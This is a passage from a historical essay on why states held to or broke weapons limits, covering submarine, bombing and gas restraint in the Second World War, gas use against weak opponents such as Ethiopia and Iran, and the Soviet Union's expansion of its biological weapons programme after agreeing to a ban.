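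The Royal Navy, by contrast, built its plans around the battleship and saw submarines as a weapon for weaker powers. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards. The *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required for merchant ships, but a German aircraft drove it off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

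As an island dependent on imports, Britain had good reason to dislike submarine attacks on trade, whatever its admirals believed. Legro replies that the navy's main expected opponent until the late 1930s was Japan, which also depended on shipping, yet the British never seriously considered a submarine blockade of it.

### The bombing of London

The two states' positions were reversed on bombing. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had believed since the First World War that heavy bombing of an enemy's homeland could win a war. Its founding chief, Hugh Trenchard, estimated that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. The German air force, the Luftwaffe, had planned mainly to defeat enemy air forces and support the army.

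On the night of 11 May 1940 British bombers struck Mönchengladbach, possibly without the government's approval, and four days later the government approved raids on Germany. The Luftwaffe did not retaliate against Britain. Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody had panicked under the strain of the battle in France, or that the RAF had acted on its own.

On 24 August twelve German bombers overshot targets about twenty miles east of London and hit the capital, killing four people. Hitler was furious and sent the crews to the infantry. Churchill sent some 100 bombers to Berlin the next day, and the reprisals ended the limit on bombing cities. The evidence that Churchill knew the bombing of London was a mistake is suggestive but incomplete. In July he had asked the RAF to be ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September, and a raid by twelve aircraft hardly looked like the start of a campaign.

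Some historians think Churchill wanted to draw German attacks away from the RAF's fighter bases and on to London. Legro points out that little direct evidence supports this and that the fighter force was not yet in serious trouble. His theory has more difficulty explaining why the Luftwaffe bombed London for months despite having no great faith in city bombing. The Luftwaffe had also bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, though historians dispute whether those counted as defended cities. Culture may explain which side was more willing to escalate, but it did little to stop the other side from following.

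Legro compared his theory of military culture with three others on seven episodes from the war at sea, the air war and the gas question. The first predicts that accidents and confusion will drive escalation, the second that states will escalate where striking first gives an advantage, and the third that all military organisations will favour escalation. By his scoring, his own theory fits all seven episodes, the third fits three, and the other two fit two each. This somewhat overstates his theory's success, since he knew the outcomes and judged the fit himself. Still, he drew his account of each service largely from its doctrine, training and equipment before the war, rather than simply inferring its beliefs from what it later did.

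### How commanders kept gas incidents from spreading

During the German invasion of Poland in September 1939, Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło, and several German soldiers died or were injured. The Germans concluded, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, though Legro thinks they hoped this more than they knew it. General Hermann Ochsner, the head of German chemical warfare, later called the finding a great relief. General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident for propaganda. Poland was already collapsing, so Germany gave up little by overlooking the attack.

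The German army was just as forgiving of the Soviet Union, which was not collapsing. In the summer of 1941 it received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve of its soldiers had mustard wounds. The army's experts concluded that perhaps a single gas bomb had fallen, and the army dropped the matter.

British commanders behaved in much the same way. In late 1940 the commander in the Middle East heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia and proposed a public threat of retaliation. The War Office refused because an unfulfilled threat might persuade Germany that Britain feared a gas war. If Italy did use gas, the War Office wanted no publicity. The army later played down Japanese gas use in China too.

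The worst incident came on 2 December 1943, when German aircraft bombed the Italian harbour of Bari. They hit an American supply ship, the *John Harvey*, which was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case Germany started a gas war. Mustard spread through the water, where many sailors were swimming, and drifted in clouds over the town. Legro reports that about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers. The Allies censored mail and allowed doctors to describe the injuries only in general terms. When they could no longer keep the secret, the Allied chiefs prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did so first.

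Legro contrasts the Allies' silence about the gas at Bari with Churchill's response to the bombs on London. The comparison is imperfect because the gas was the Allies' own, so there was no German breach to punish. German commanders might have taken the cargo as evidence of a planned attack, and publicity would have made that more likely.

At Anzio in 1944 the risk of misunderstanding was greater. A German shell hit an Allied depot that held chemical munitions, and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German accepted his word. The story rests on the later recollection of Lord Ritchie-Calder, who had worked on wartime propaganda at the Foreign Office, so it is weaker evidence than the others. If it is right, one exchange between the commanders cleared up a doubt that could have started a gas war.

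### Fear of retaliation

The usual explanation for this restraint is that each side feared retaliation in kind. On 10 May 1942 Churchill warned in a radio address that if Germany used gas on the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on German cities. The United States joined Britain in renouncing first use while promising to retaliate, a policy that The New York Review of Books likens to later nuclear strategy. Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* concludes that practical deterrence, rather than moral scruples, kept the weapons in storage.

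Fear of retaliation also fits Germany's failure to use tabun, the gas that offered it the greatest advantage. Tabun was a nerve agent far deadlier than mustard gas, and only Germany had made it. In 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros reportedly told Hitler that the Allies probably had something similar. Ambros was wrong, but if Hitler believed him, the prospect of retaliation would have deterred him as much as if the Allies had had such a weapon.

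Fear of retaliation alone does not explain why Germany and Britain held back gas, because both could also retaliate against cities with ordinary bombs, and the limit on bombing still failed. One possible further reason is that gas offered less military advantage than it had in 1915, when Germany used it against troops who had no protection and could not reply in kind for five months. By 1939 both armies had masks, and Britain had issued them to most civilians. The side that used gas first could expect only a short advantage before everyone had to fight in masks.

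Many of Britain's military chiefs objected to the promise to retaliate on behalf of an ally because they had no way to check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas. A false report from a distant front could have committed Britain to gassing German cities.

### A taboo against gas

The political scientist Richard Price argues that fear alone cannot explain the special place of gas. In *The World's Red Line* (Price 2013), he describes gas as a weapon that carries its own moral stigma. He and Nina Tannenwald trace how that stigma arose and attribute much of it to luck.

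The delegates at The Hague in 1899 agreed to ban gas shells largely because nobody had any and the ban seemed unimportant. After the First World War, chemical firms and gas-warfare officers in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks, the firms to win tariffs and the officers to save their departments. The fear this created strengthened the case for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its use anyway, and diplomats at Geneva reused his clause in 1925.

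Price and Tannenwald conclude that deterrence worked for gas because politicians had already treated its use as crossing an important line. Otherwise, they argue, armies would probably have come to treat it as an ordinary weapon, as they did incendiary bombs. They also point to wars such as Korea and Algeria, in which the stronger side did not use gas even though it did not have to fear retaliation in kind.

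The conduct of the leaders in the Second World War is weak evidence that a moral taboo kept Germany and Britain from using gas on each other. In 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study using gas on Germany. He dismissed the moral objections as a change of fashion, arguing that everyone had used gas in the previous war without complaint from the churches. Hitler's government murdered millions of people with gas in its death camps while its army kept gas off the battlefield, so its restraint there did not come from horror at poisoning people.

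That does not refute Price's argument, which is more about which weapons armies and governments regarded as normal than about what any leader felt. The submarine rules are a harder problem for it, because sinking passenger ships was also widely reviled and forbidden by treaty, yet the limit collapsed within weeks. Stigma may have helped make gas a recognisable threshold, but it cannot by itself explain why states held back from one condemned practice and not the other.

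### Were the armies simply not ready?

The third common explanation, that neither side was ready for a gas war, partly explains the restraint early in the war, when stocks were limited and the services had given gas little attention. It does not explain the later years, because by 1944 both Britain and Germany had large stocks, trained units and plans, and British planners thought gas might help a stalled offensive in Italy or France.

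Price and Tannenwald argue that the lack of readiness for gas warfare itself needs explaining, and that legal and moral opposition kept gas out of ordinary military planning. Legro offers more mundane reasons. British Army officers looked down on technical work, and in the First World War they had resented interference by civilian chemists and the privileges of the special gas companies. The RAF was better suited to gas but gave it up when gas threatened to take money from high-explosive and incendiary bombs. When Churchill raised the question of using gas in 1944, the chiefs of staff, led by the RAF, did not want to cut those bomb loads to make room for it. German officers thought gas would slow fast attacks because the munitions would clog supply lines and casualties would need long care.

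Legro's account has better support in the records of what officers wanted and why. Law and public opinion may still have had an indirect effect, by keeping budgets low and making gas a poor career choice for ambitious officers.

His theory explains 1915 less well. Gas was no better suited then to the rapid movement the German army preferred, and Legro notes that its officers were sceptical. They agreed to try gas because its supporters promised it would end the stalemate. So a service that dislikes a weapon can still accept it when its preferred way of fighting has failed and someone offers the weapon as a solution. In 1940 the German army was winning quickly by its own methods, and no adviser with Haber's influence was pressing it to use gas.

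### Germany in 1945

Looming defeat was not enough to make Germany break the ban on gas in the last months of the war, even though it was fighting on its own soil and had a chemical weapon that the Allies lacked. Planners on both sides thought the main effect of gas was to slow movement, which would have made it more useful to a retreating army than to an advancing one.

Germany became more careful with its chemical weapons. The high command ordered stocks moved rather than destroyed, because it feared that an explosion would give the Allies an excuse to begin a gas war, and it gave them priority on scarce transport. On 18 April 1945 an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around. The military then recommended halting the transfers and telling the Allies where the stocks were. Hitler refused, but the accident did not lead to escalation.

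The historian Frederic Brown has suggested that Hitler ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that his officers did not carry them out. If so, defeat pushed Hitler towards breaking the ban, but his officers had reason to refuse. Allied aircraft could still have gassed the remaining German cities, and officers who expected to surrender within weeks had little to gain. Whether or not Brown is right, Germany did not use gas in 1945, which counts against the idea that desperation is enough to make a state break a ban.

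### Marshall's proposal to use gas on Japan

The United States, by contrast, was winning the war in the Pacific that spring, but its casualties were rising. Nearly 7,000 Americans had died on the small island of Iwo Jima, and the battle for Okinawa was still going on. Japanese troops fought from caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective, and Price and Tannenwald judge that the United States had no retaliation to fear.

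On 29 May 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, raised the use of gas with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the notes of Stimson's assistant, John McCloy, Marshall was thinking of using gas, perhaps mustard, on a limited scale against the last pockets of resistance and away from civilians. He thought it no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers, which American troops were already using. Germany had defended its chlorine attack at Ypres in much the same way. Senator David Reed had made a similar argument against ratifying the Geneva Protocol, saying the ban would force Americans to blow up or bayonet enemies whom gas would merely blind for an hour.

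*Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) uses Marshall's case to examine what happens when a taboo conflicts with another strong norm. Psychologists have found that people refuse to trade some values for money or convenience and resent being asked to. But when two such values conflict, people do weigh them against each other, with regret. A general who feels bound not to use gas also feels bound not to waste his soldiers' lives. Dolan argues that such a conflict can stop the taboo from constraining an individual.

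*Too Brutal for War*, a modern survey experiment, found a similar ordering in public opinion. People preferred conventional strikes to chemical ones even when the strikes were otherwise the same, but casualty estimates influenced them most. The respondents were judging hypothetical operations, so the result is weak evidence of how officials choose during a war.

Marshall's proposal is evidence about the taboo more than about treaties, because the United States had not yet joined the Geneva Protocol. But using gas on Japan would have broken Franklin Roosevelt's public pledge in 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless an enemy used it first. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, told Marshall that the pledge had settled the matter. Japan surrendered in August 1945, after two atomic bombs, so nobody can know whether the United States would have kept the pledge during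 an invasion of Japan's home islands.

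## Why has gas so often been used against opponents who could not reply in kind?

In 1945 the United States held back from using gas against Japan, which had little means of replying. Four other governments did use gas against such opponents: Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen, and Iraq against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. Iraq's campaign is the best documented. It also provides a test of whether the victims' weakness mattered, because in 1991 Iraq had gas ready when it went to war with a coalition that could hit back hard.

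### Ethiopia, China and Yemen

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined in autumn 1935, around the time Italian troops invaded. The advance was slower than Mussolini wanted, and in December an Ethiopian counter-offensive drove part of his army back. Italian aircraft began dropping mustard bombs and later sprayed mustard over soldiers, rivers and pasture. They used several hundred tonnes against troops who had no masks and often no boots. The Italian government denied using gas, then justified it as a reprisal for Ethiopian cruelty to prisoners, and did not officially admit it until 1996. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions for the invasion, though not on oil. It added no penalty for the gas and lifted the sanctions in July 1936, days after the exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, had described the attacks to its assembly. Britain and France did not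 want to push Mussolini towards Germany.

Japan was not bound by the Protocol, but its gas attacks in China from 1937 still help show when governments use gas. The Japanese army won most of its battles but had to hold a vast country against larger, badly equipped Chinese armies. It started with tear gas, added vomiting agents in 1938 and later used the blister agents mustard and lewisite. By Chinese counts, it made about 2,000 gas attacks. Army orders told units to mix the gas with ordinary smoke and leave no evidence, and the government denied using it. In May 1938 the League's Council recalled that international law condemned toxic gas, but did nothing more.

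Egypt had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1928, but North Yemen had not joined. If the Protocol is read as a contract that binds members only toward each other, Egypt owed North Yemen nothing under it. From 1962, as many as 70,000 Egyptian troops supported the new Yemeni republic against royalist tribesmen, who fought from mountains and caves. *Chemical Weapons in the Middle East* (Carus 1988) cites American estimates of 32 gas attacks between 1963 and 1967, possibly including some with nerve agents. The weapons seem to have come from the Soviet Union, though some may have been British mustard left in Egypt after the Second World War. Egypt denied using gas. Red Cross doctors who examined victims in 1967 thought toxic gas had probably killed them. Saudi Arabia complained to the UN, which did not get involved. Carus writes that most governments did not want to damage their relations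 with Egypt, and that many experts refused to believe the reports.

### How Iraq moved from tear gas to nerve agents

Iran joined the Protocol in 1929 and Iraq in 1931, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988*. Iraq reserved the right to disregard the ban against any state whose forces broke it. In September 1980 its president, Saddam Hussein, invaded Iran, expecting to win in about five days. By mid-1982 Iran had driven his army out, refused a ceasefire and set out to overthrow him. Iran had almost three times Iraq's population, and it sent waves of infantry, some of them unarmed boys, against the Iraqi lines. Saddam thus faced both battlefield pressure and a threat to his regime's survival.

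Iraqi officers had worked on gas since the early 1970s with poor results. In June 1981, after Iraq had failed to win a quick victory over Iran, the defence ministry launched an industrial programme. West German firms supervised construction of its main plant under the cover of pesticide production. By the end of the war with Iran, Iraq could make about 2,000 tonnes of chemical agents a year, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program*, a research paper from August 1990.

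The table covers Iraq's use of gas from the first tear gas to the nerve agents of 1988. The military details come mainly from the CIA's 1986 assessment *Iran-Iraq* and the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. Most of the information on the UN's responses comes from Asadzade's *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (2024).

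| Period | What Iraq used | Situation at the front | Foreign response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Tear gas | Iran had regained its territory and was attacking into Iraq | Little notice |
| August to November 1983 | Mustard | Iranian attacks in the north | A private American protest |
| February to March 1984 | Mustard and the nerve agent tabun | Iranian offensive in the south | American condemnation; a Security Council statement that did not name Iraq |
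| February to March 1986 | 100 tonnes or more of mustard and tabun | Iran captured the Faw peninsula | A Council resolution that did not name Iraq, then a statement, which carries less legal weight, that did |
| 1987 to 1988 | Mustard, tabun and large amounts of sarin | Gas attacks on towns from June 1987; Iraqi offensives from April 1988 | Further resolutions that did not name Iraq; American intelligence for Iraqi forces |

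Iraq told the UN that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard, 140 of tabun and over 600 of sarin between 1983 and 1988. It fired almost two-thirds of its chemical munitions in the last 18 months.

Gas helped Iraq more at some points in its war with Iran than at others. In November 1983 mustard gas helped to stop an Iranian attack. By 1986 the Iranians were better prepared, Iraqi pilots were bombing from too high, and some units released gas when the wind was blowing towards them. The CIA judged that gas had neither halted the Iranian advance at Faw nor made Iraq's counter-attack succeed, and it doubted that chemical weapons would decide the war.

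That forecast was too confident. In 1986 Saddam gave corps commanders authority to release gas, which let them plan battles around it. In April 1988 Iraq retook the peninsula in 36 hours, using nerve agents and far larger forces. A CIA warning memorandum, *Iraq -- Likely Increased Use of Chemical Warfare* (Allen, 1988), reported growing evidence that chemical weapons had contributed significantly to the victory.

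Protection against gas greatly reduced deaths. Iranian figures up to April 1987 list 27,571 gas casualties and only 262 deaths. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town whose people had no masks, and killed about 5,000. Iran's leaders feared that Tehran or Tabriz would be next. Asadzade argues that this fear was decisive in Iran's decision to accept a ceasefire that summer. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, cited Iraq's chemical weapons when he explained the decision, though Iran was also short of volunteers and money.

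### Why foreign governments held back

A State Department paper in Battle's *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (2003), a collection of declassified documents, records that Iraq stopped using gas after the American protest of November 1983 and resumed in February 1984. Private pressure may have worked for a few months. Iraq may also have had less need for gas until the next large Iranian offensive that February.

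The United States protested Iraq's use of gas but did not penalize Iraq for it. When the State Department publicly condemned Iraq in March 1984, a reporter asked whether this would affect American plans for closer ties, and the spokesman said no. An Iraqi diplomat asked the Americans to support a Security Council statement that named no offender, instead of a resolution. The Council issued such a statement, and in November the United States and Iraq restored full diplomatic relations. Two years later the CIA concluded that the political consequences had been so minor that Iraq was unlikely to stop using gas.

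Western governments also restricted exports of the chemicals Iraq needed. The CIA thought these controls had slowed the programme somewhat, but Iraq bought chemicals through front companies and started building its own plants. In May 1988 Taha Yasin Ramadan, Iraq's first deputy prime minister, told an Egyptian newspaper that Iraq rejected any international request not to use certain weapons, and called the international community weak.

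Most of the governments that could have punished Iraq for using gas were more afraid that it would lose the war to Iran. Iran's revolutionary government had held American diplomats hostage, wanted to spread its revolution and threatened the Gulf's oil trade. In 1983 State Department officials gave other reasons for only monitoring Iraq's chemical weapons programme, such as American neutrality and the poor chance that doing more would succeed, but the United States was already tilting towards Iraq. In April 1984 President Reagan ordered plans "to avert an Iraqi collapse" in the same directive that called for a condemnation of chemical warfare. Britain and France urged restraint at the UN, the Soviet Union supplied Iraq with weapons, and the Gulf monarchies financed it. Later in the war, after a warning that Basra might fall, Reagan reportedly wrote that an Iranian victory was unacceptable.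 The Pakistani newspaper Dawn attributes that story to Rick Francona, a former American military officer.

With so many protectors, Iraq could get by with thin excuses. After Halabja, an American spokesman suggested that Iran had used gas there too, but according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, this claim may have rested on conjecture. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that Iraq had used gas but said Iran had started it. Saddam later said Iran first used gas in the battle for Khorramshahr in 1980. If that were true, Iraq's reservation would have released it from the Protocol. But the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us* reports that Iraq's own military intelligence files list only four Iranian uses of gas up to April 1987, all tear gas and the first in 1983.

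### Could Iran have replied?

Iran began a chemical weapons programme in 1983 in response to Iraq's attacks, according to *Offensive Chemical Warfare Programs in the Middle East* (1990), an American defence paper published by Iran Watch. Iran later declared making 24 tonnes of mustard agents in 1987 and 1988, about a hundredth of what Iraq said it had used. The CIA said Iran made limited use of gas late in the war, but Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute, finds no definitive proof that it used any.

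Iran's restraint may have been partly a choice. Khomeini reportedly issued a religious ruling against chemical weapons, and Simonen's *Chemical weapons, Ayatollah Khomeini and Islamic law* treats religion as a major influence on Iranian policy. But nobody has released the text of the ruling, and the programme went ahead. Whatever the reason for Iran's restraint, Saddam could expect no serious reply. According to the 1990 CIA paper, Iran's lack of a significant capability "undoubtedly" influenced his decision to use gas.

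Iran could not have retaliated with gas in 1980 either, yet independent observers confirmed no Iraqi use of lethal gas in the first two years of the war. The Trench notes that Iranian accounts date the first chemical attacks to January 1981. For much of that period, Iraq was advancing or holding ground and had little mustard gas. It began using gas on a large scale once Iranian infantry threatened to break through and Iraqi factories could supply the front.

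### Why Iraq did not use gas on the coalition in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out in early 1991. Iraq had deployed 1,000 nerve-agent bombs and 50 chemical missile warheads, but the missiles it fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia carried conventional warheads. On the usual account, it never used gas against the coalition. *Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War* (1997) disputes this, but the US Defense Department found no confirmed attack.

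Many officials and scholars credit threats of retaliation with preventing gas attacks. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that he and his country would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons. Several Iraqi officials later said they had feared a nuclear reply, though Bush and his advisers had privately decided against one. The letter also warned Iraq against destroying Kuwait's oil installations. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, so the threat did not deter everything it covered.

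Saddam may also have been saving the gas in case the coalition marched on Baghdad. The Iraq Survey Group assessed that he believed his chemical weapons, and his commanders' authority to use them, had helped to keep the Americans from going that far. While the coalition's aim was limited to Kuwait, using gas would have given it a reason to remove him. But according to press reports cited in the 1997 article, commanders had permission to use gas as soon as the coalition's ground attack began. If those reports are right, the commanders held back even though they were allowed to use it.

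The speed of the campaign may also explain why Iraq did not use gas in 1991. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and Iraqi gunners had learned their chemical tactics against infantry whose attacks they could see coming. But speed cannot explain why Iraq held back in the weeks before the ground attack, when large coalition forces were within range of its missiles.

Iraq also faced practical obstacles to using gas. Its sarin was impure and deteriorated in storage, and technicians had to pour the second ingredient into the newer bombs shortly before take-off. Coalition bombing had kept most of the Iraqi air force on the ground or driven it to Iran. The wind had often caused Iraq trouble in the earlier war, and coalition troops had masks and protective suits.

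These obstacles did not stop Iraq from using sarin within days of the ceasefire. In March 1991 Shia rebels took Karbala, and on 7 March technicians at an air base mixed sarin for helicopters to drop on the rebels. The Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991*, which draws on the Iraq Survey Group's interviews with former weapons staff, puts the number of bombs at 10 to 32. Most probably failed because they were designed for fast jets. Officials had rejected mustard gas because it was too easy to detect and coalition troops were still in southern Iraq.

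Within two weeks, Saddam's government had refrained from gassing the coalition, which could punish it, and had gassed rebels who could not. This is strong evidence that he weighed the likely reply. It is not proof, because the threat to him had also grown. The coalition had stopped short of Baghdad, while the rebels were taking cities.

### Testing the claim on other weak opponents

A government with usable gas and a military reason to use it may be more likely to do so when its opponent cannot retaliate. This would help explain why gas use in Morrow's data was so often one-sided. All four governments in this section also fought a stronger enemy within about ten years of starting to use gas.

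| State | Used gas against | Did not use gas against |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Britain, 1940–43 |
| Japan | China, 1937–45 | The United States and Britain, 1941–45, apart from a few small incidents |
| Egypt | Yemeni royalists, 1963–67 | Israel, 1967–73 |
| Iraq | Iran and Iraqi Kurds, 1983–88; Shia rebels, 1991 | The US-led coalition, 1991 |

Stronger enemies could retaliate, but they also usually had better masks and faster-moving armies, so gas was likely to be less useful against them. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the 1967 war, which left Egypt few means of delivering gas. Carus thinks Egypt refrained because of the damage Israeli retaliation would probably have done. That explanation fits the 1973 war better than the 1967 war, since by 1973, according to American officials, Israel had offensive chemical weapons.

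Many weak opponents escaped gas. Iraq overran Kuwait in two days in 1990 without it, probably because it had no need. The Soviet army lost heavily against Finland in the winter of 1939–40 and left its large gas stocks unused. In late 1950 Chinese infantry drove American forces down the Korean peninsula in mass attacks much like those Iraq later answered with mustard, but the Americans did not use gas. Price and Tannenwald attribute this to the taboo, but China's ally, the Soviet Union, could have replied in kind. France in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam used irritant gases, which could kill in caves and tunnels, but did not go on to mustard or nerve agents as Iraq did. An opponent's weakness therefore removes one reason for restraint but does not make the use of gas likely.

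An ally can also threaten to retaliate on a weak country's behalf. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned Japan that if it went on using gas in China, the United States would respond with gas. Japanese gas attacks became less frequent, and in 1944 the high command ordered them to stop. By then American bombers were coming within reach of Japanese cities, which gave Japan another reason to fear American gas, so the warning may not fully explain the change. No country made a similar promise to Ethiopia, the Yemeni royalists or Iran.

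## Why did the Soviet Union expand its biological weapons programme after agreeing to a ban?

The Soviet Union broke the ban on germ weapons secretly and in peacetime, whereas Italy, Egypt and Iraq all broke the ban on gas during wars. Soviet leaders approved a large expansion of their biological weapons programme around the end of 1971, as their diplomats were completing the Biological Weapons Convention, and the work continued for about twenty years. The Soviet Union was not then at war with either of its main rivals, the United States and China, so this is the clearest case of a state breaking a ban under competitive pressure.

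Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from a long history that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published in 2012. They interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book. The defence ministry's papers remain secret. Rimmington's *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* draws on some official documents from Russian state archives, and a set of Communist Party papers from 1986 to 1992 has also come to light. For the 1971 decision, historians still depend mostly on what scientists remembered or had heard from military colleagues.

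### A faltering programme and a treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union began work on germ weapons in 1928. In 1945 the Red Army captured staff of Unit 731, Japan's germ warfare unit in Manchuria, and the information they revealed helped the Soviet programme grow. By the late 1960s it had stalled. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, suggests two reasons. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons far less important. Soviet biology had also fallen behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose influence led the state to ban the teaching of genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, later claimed that the military command considered closing it.

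The weapons were also losing support abroad. Britain proposed a separate treaty on them in July 1969, and President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November. The Soviet Union at first opposed the British proposal, then presented its own draft in March 1971. It and the United States submitted identical texts that August, according to Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*.

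In testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) notes that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. "On-site verification" may suggest more than Britain had offered. In a written answer to Parliament in November 1971, a British minister said the main omissions from the new text were an express ban on use and a procedure for complaints of use, involving the UN Secretary-General (Hansard, 1971). That procedure would have started only after an alleged attack and would not have sent inspectors to look for hidden production, so deleting it probably did little to protect the Soviet programme.

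The final text still suited a government that meant to cheat. A member that suspected another of a violation could consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The American negotiators had also accepted these terms, so Soviet deception alone does not explain the treaty's weakness.

### Zilinskas's six factors

Zilinskas identifies six factors behind the decision to expand. The evidence for them is uneven, and he infers several of the motives from the programme's later activities.

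The old programme gave its supporters a base inside the defence ministry. Their leader was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had been highly decorated for evacuating about 100,000 wounded men from Kharkov during the Second World War. He ran the military's germ weapons work from soon after Stalin's death in 1953 until he retired in 1985. He had a direct interest in keeping the programme, since closing it would have abolished his own department. Published biographies and Soviet medical writings document his career, but the account of his struggle with sceptical officers comes from Domaradskij.

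The Soviet Union could hide the new work within its large civilian industry. Its factories already grew microbes to make medicines, food supplements and protein, so another institute or fermentation plant would not look odd. This is the best-supported factor, because Western experts later visited many of the sites and former employees described how the cover worked. That evidence shows the cover was useful, but not that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed it before deciding to expand the programme.

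Influential scientists wanted money for genetics and presented it as a way to make weapons. The most important was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, at about 36, and then one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He saw Western laboratories pulling ahead in genetic engineering. He told the leadership that the US Defense Department would probably use the new methods to make deadlier germs, so the Soviet Union had to master those methods first.

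Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov put this case to the party's Central Committee in a memorandum of 1970 or early 1971. The memorandum was modelled on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had heard about it from friends in the Academy but had never read it. Lecture slides on the 2012 history from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, list three other scientists behind the memorandum and describe their motive as "parochial". Ovchinnikov reportedly joked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs but everybody would pay for one weapon, though Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be invented.

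Almost all of this account rests on interviews. The former scientists nearly all named Ovchinnikov as the man who won the leadership over, which makes the claim less likely to reflect one person's grudge or bad memory. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute, a friendlier witness, supported the account by publicly praising him for convincing the country's leaders that they needed "biosecurity" programmes. The director also said that five Academy institutes had joined the work.

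The Soviet military habitually copied new American technology, according to Zilinskas, who relies on interviews that John Hines and two colleagues held with former Soviet planners between 1990 and 1993. The planners described many systems they had built because the Americans had them. But they talked mainly about nuclear forces, and the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the study's two volumes. Zilinskas supposes that probably nobody in the General Staff, the military's central planning body, opposed the new programme. But according to the CISSM slides, the defence ministry was "not enthused" and kept using its older methods for part of the work. If so, the push from Smirnov and the scientists mattered more than any general desire for new weapons.

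The General Staff also thought the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the balance of military, economic and political strength between the two sides, was unfavourable. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner, recalled that around 1970 the Soviet Union lagged in the quality of its missiles and in nuclear command and control. Border fighting had also broken out with China in 1969. Danilevich said the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West.

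Zilinskas infers from this that planners wanted biological weapons for possible wars with the United States and China. Disease would strike the survivors of a nuclear exchange with the United States and slow American recovery, and it would offset China's enormous army. Many of the scientists he interviewed did name China as the target, but none of them had the clearance to see war plans.

The weapons the programme built do not fit the American half of this theory well. Leitenberg found that the Soviet military planned to deliver germs from medium bombers, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, and he found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. That would make Europe and China the likely targets. He and Zilinskas could not determine in their book whom the weapons were for. The General Staff's fears of America and China are well documented,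 but the link between those fears and the biological weapons is an inference.

Finally, the leaders could expect to keep the programme secret. The treaty had no inspectors, and even within the General Staff probably only a few people knew about it. Weapons the enemy did not know about could not deter him, so the Soviet Union gave up deterrence in return for surprise and a reputation for keeping its word. The convention let a member leave at three months' notice, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no state has ever done, but leaving would have told the Americans what to look for. This sixth factor is plausible mainly because the secret held for so long, as no known document records how the leaders judged the risk of discovery.

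### Did American deception feed the programme?

Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the programme that the United States was still making germ weapons. This was false, but American agencies had helped spread it. From about 1965, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States had secretly kept its offensive programme. According to the CISSM slides, Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, was one of the agents in the wider operation. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

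*Polyakov's Run* (2000), an early public account of the affair by the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, traces a reference in a Soviet archive index to a secret decree of August 1967. The decree reviewed evidence of a successful American programme and ordered matching preparations. The United States did have a programme in 1967, so Soviet suspicion predated the false messages of 1969 to 1971.

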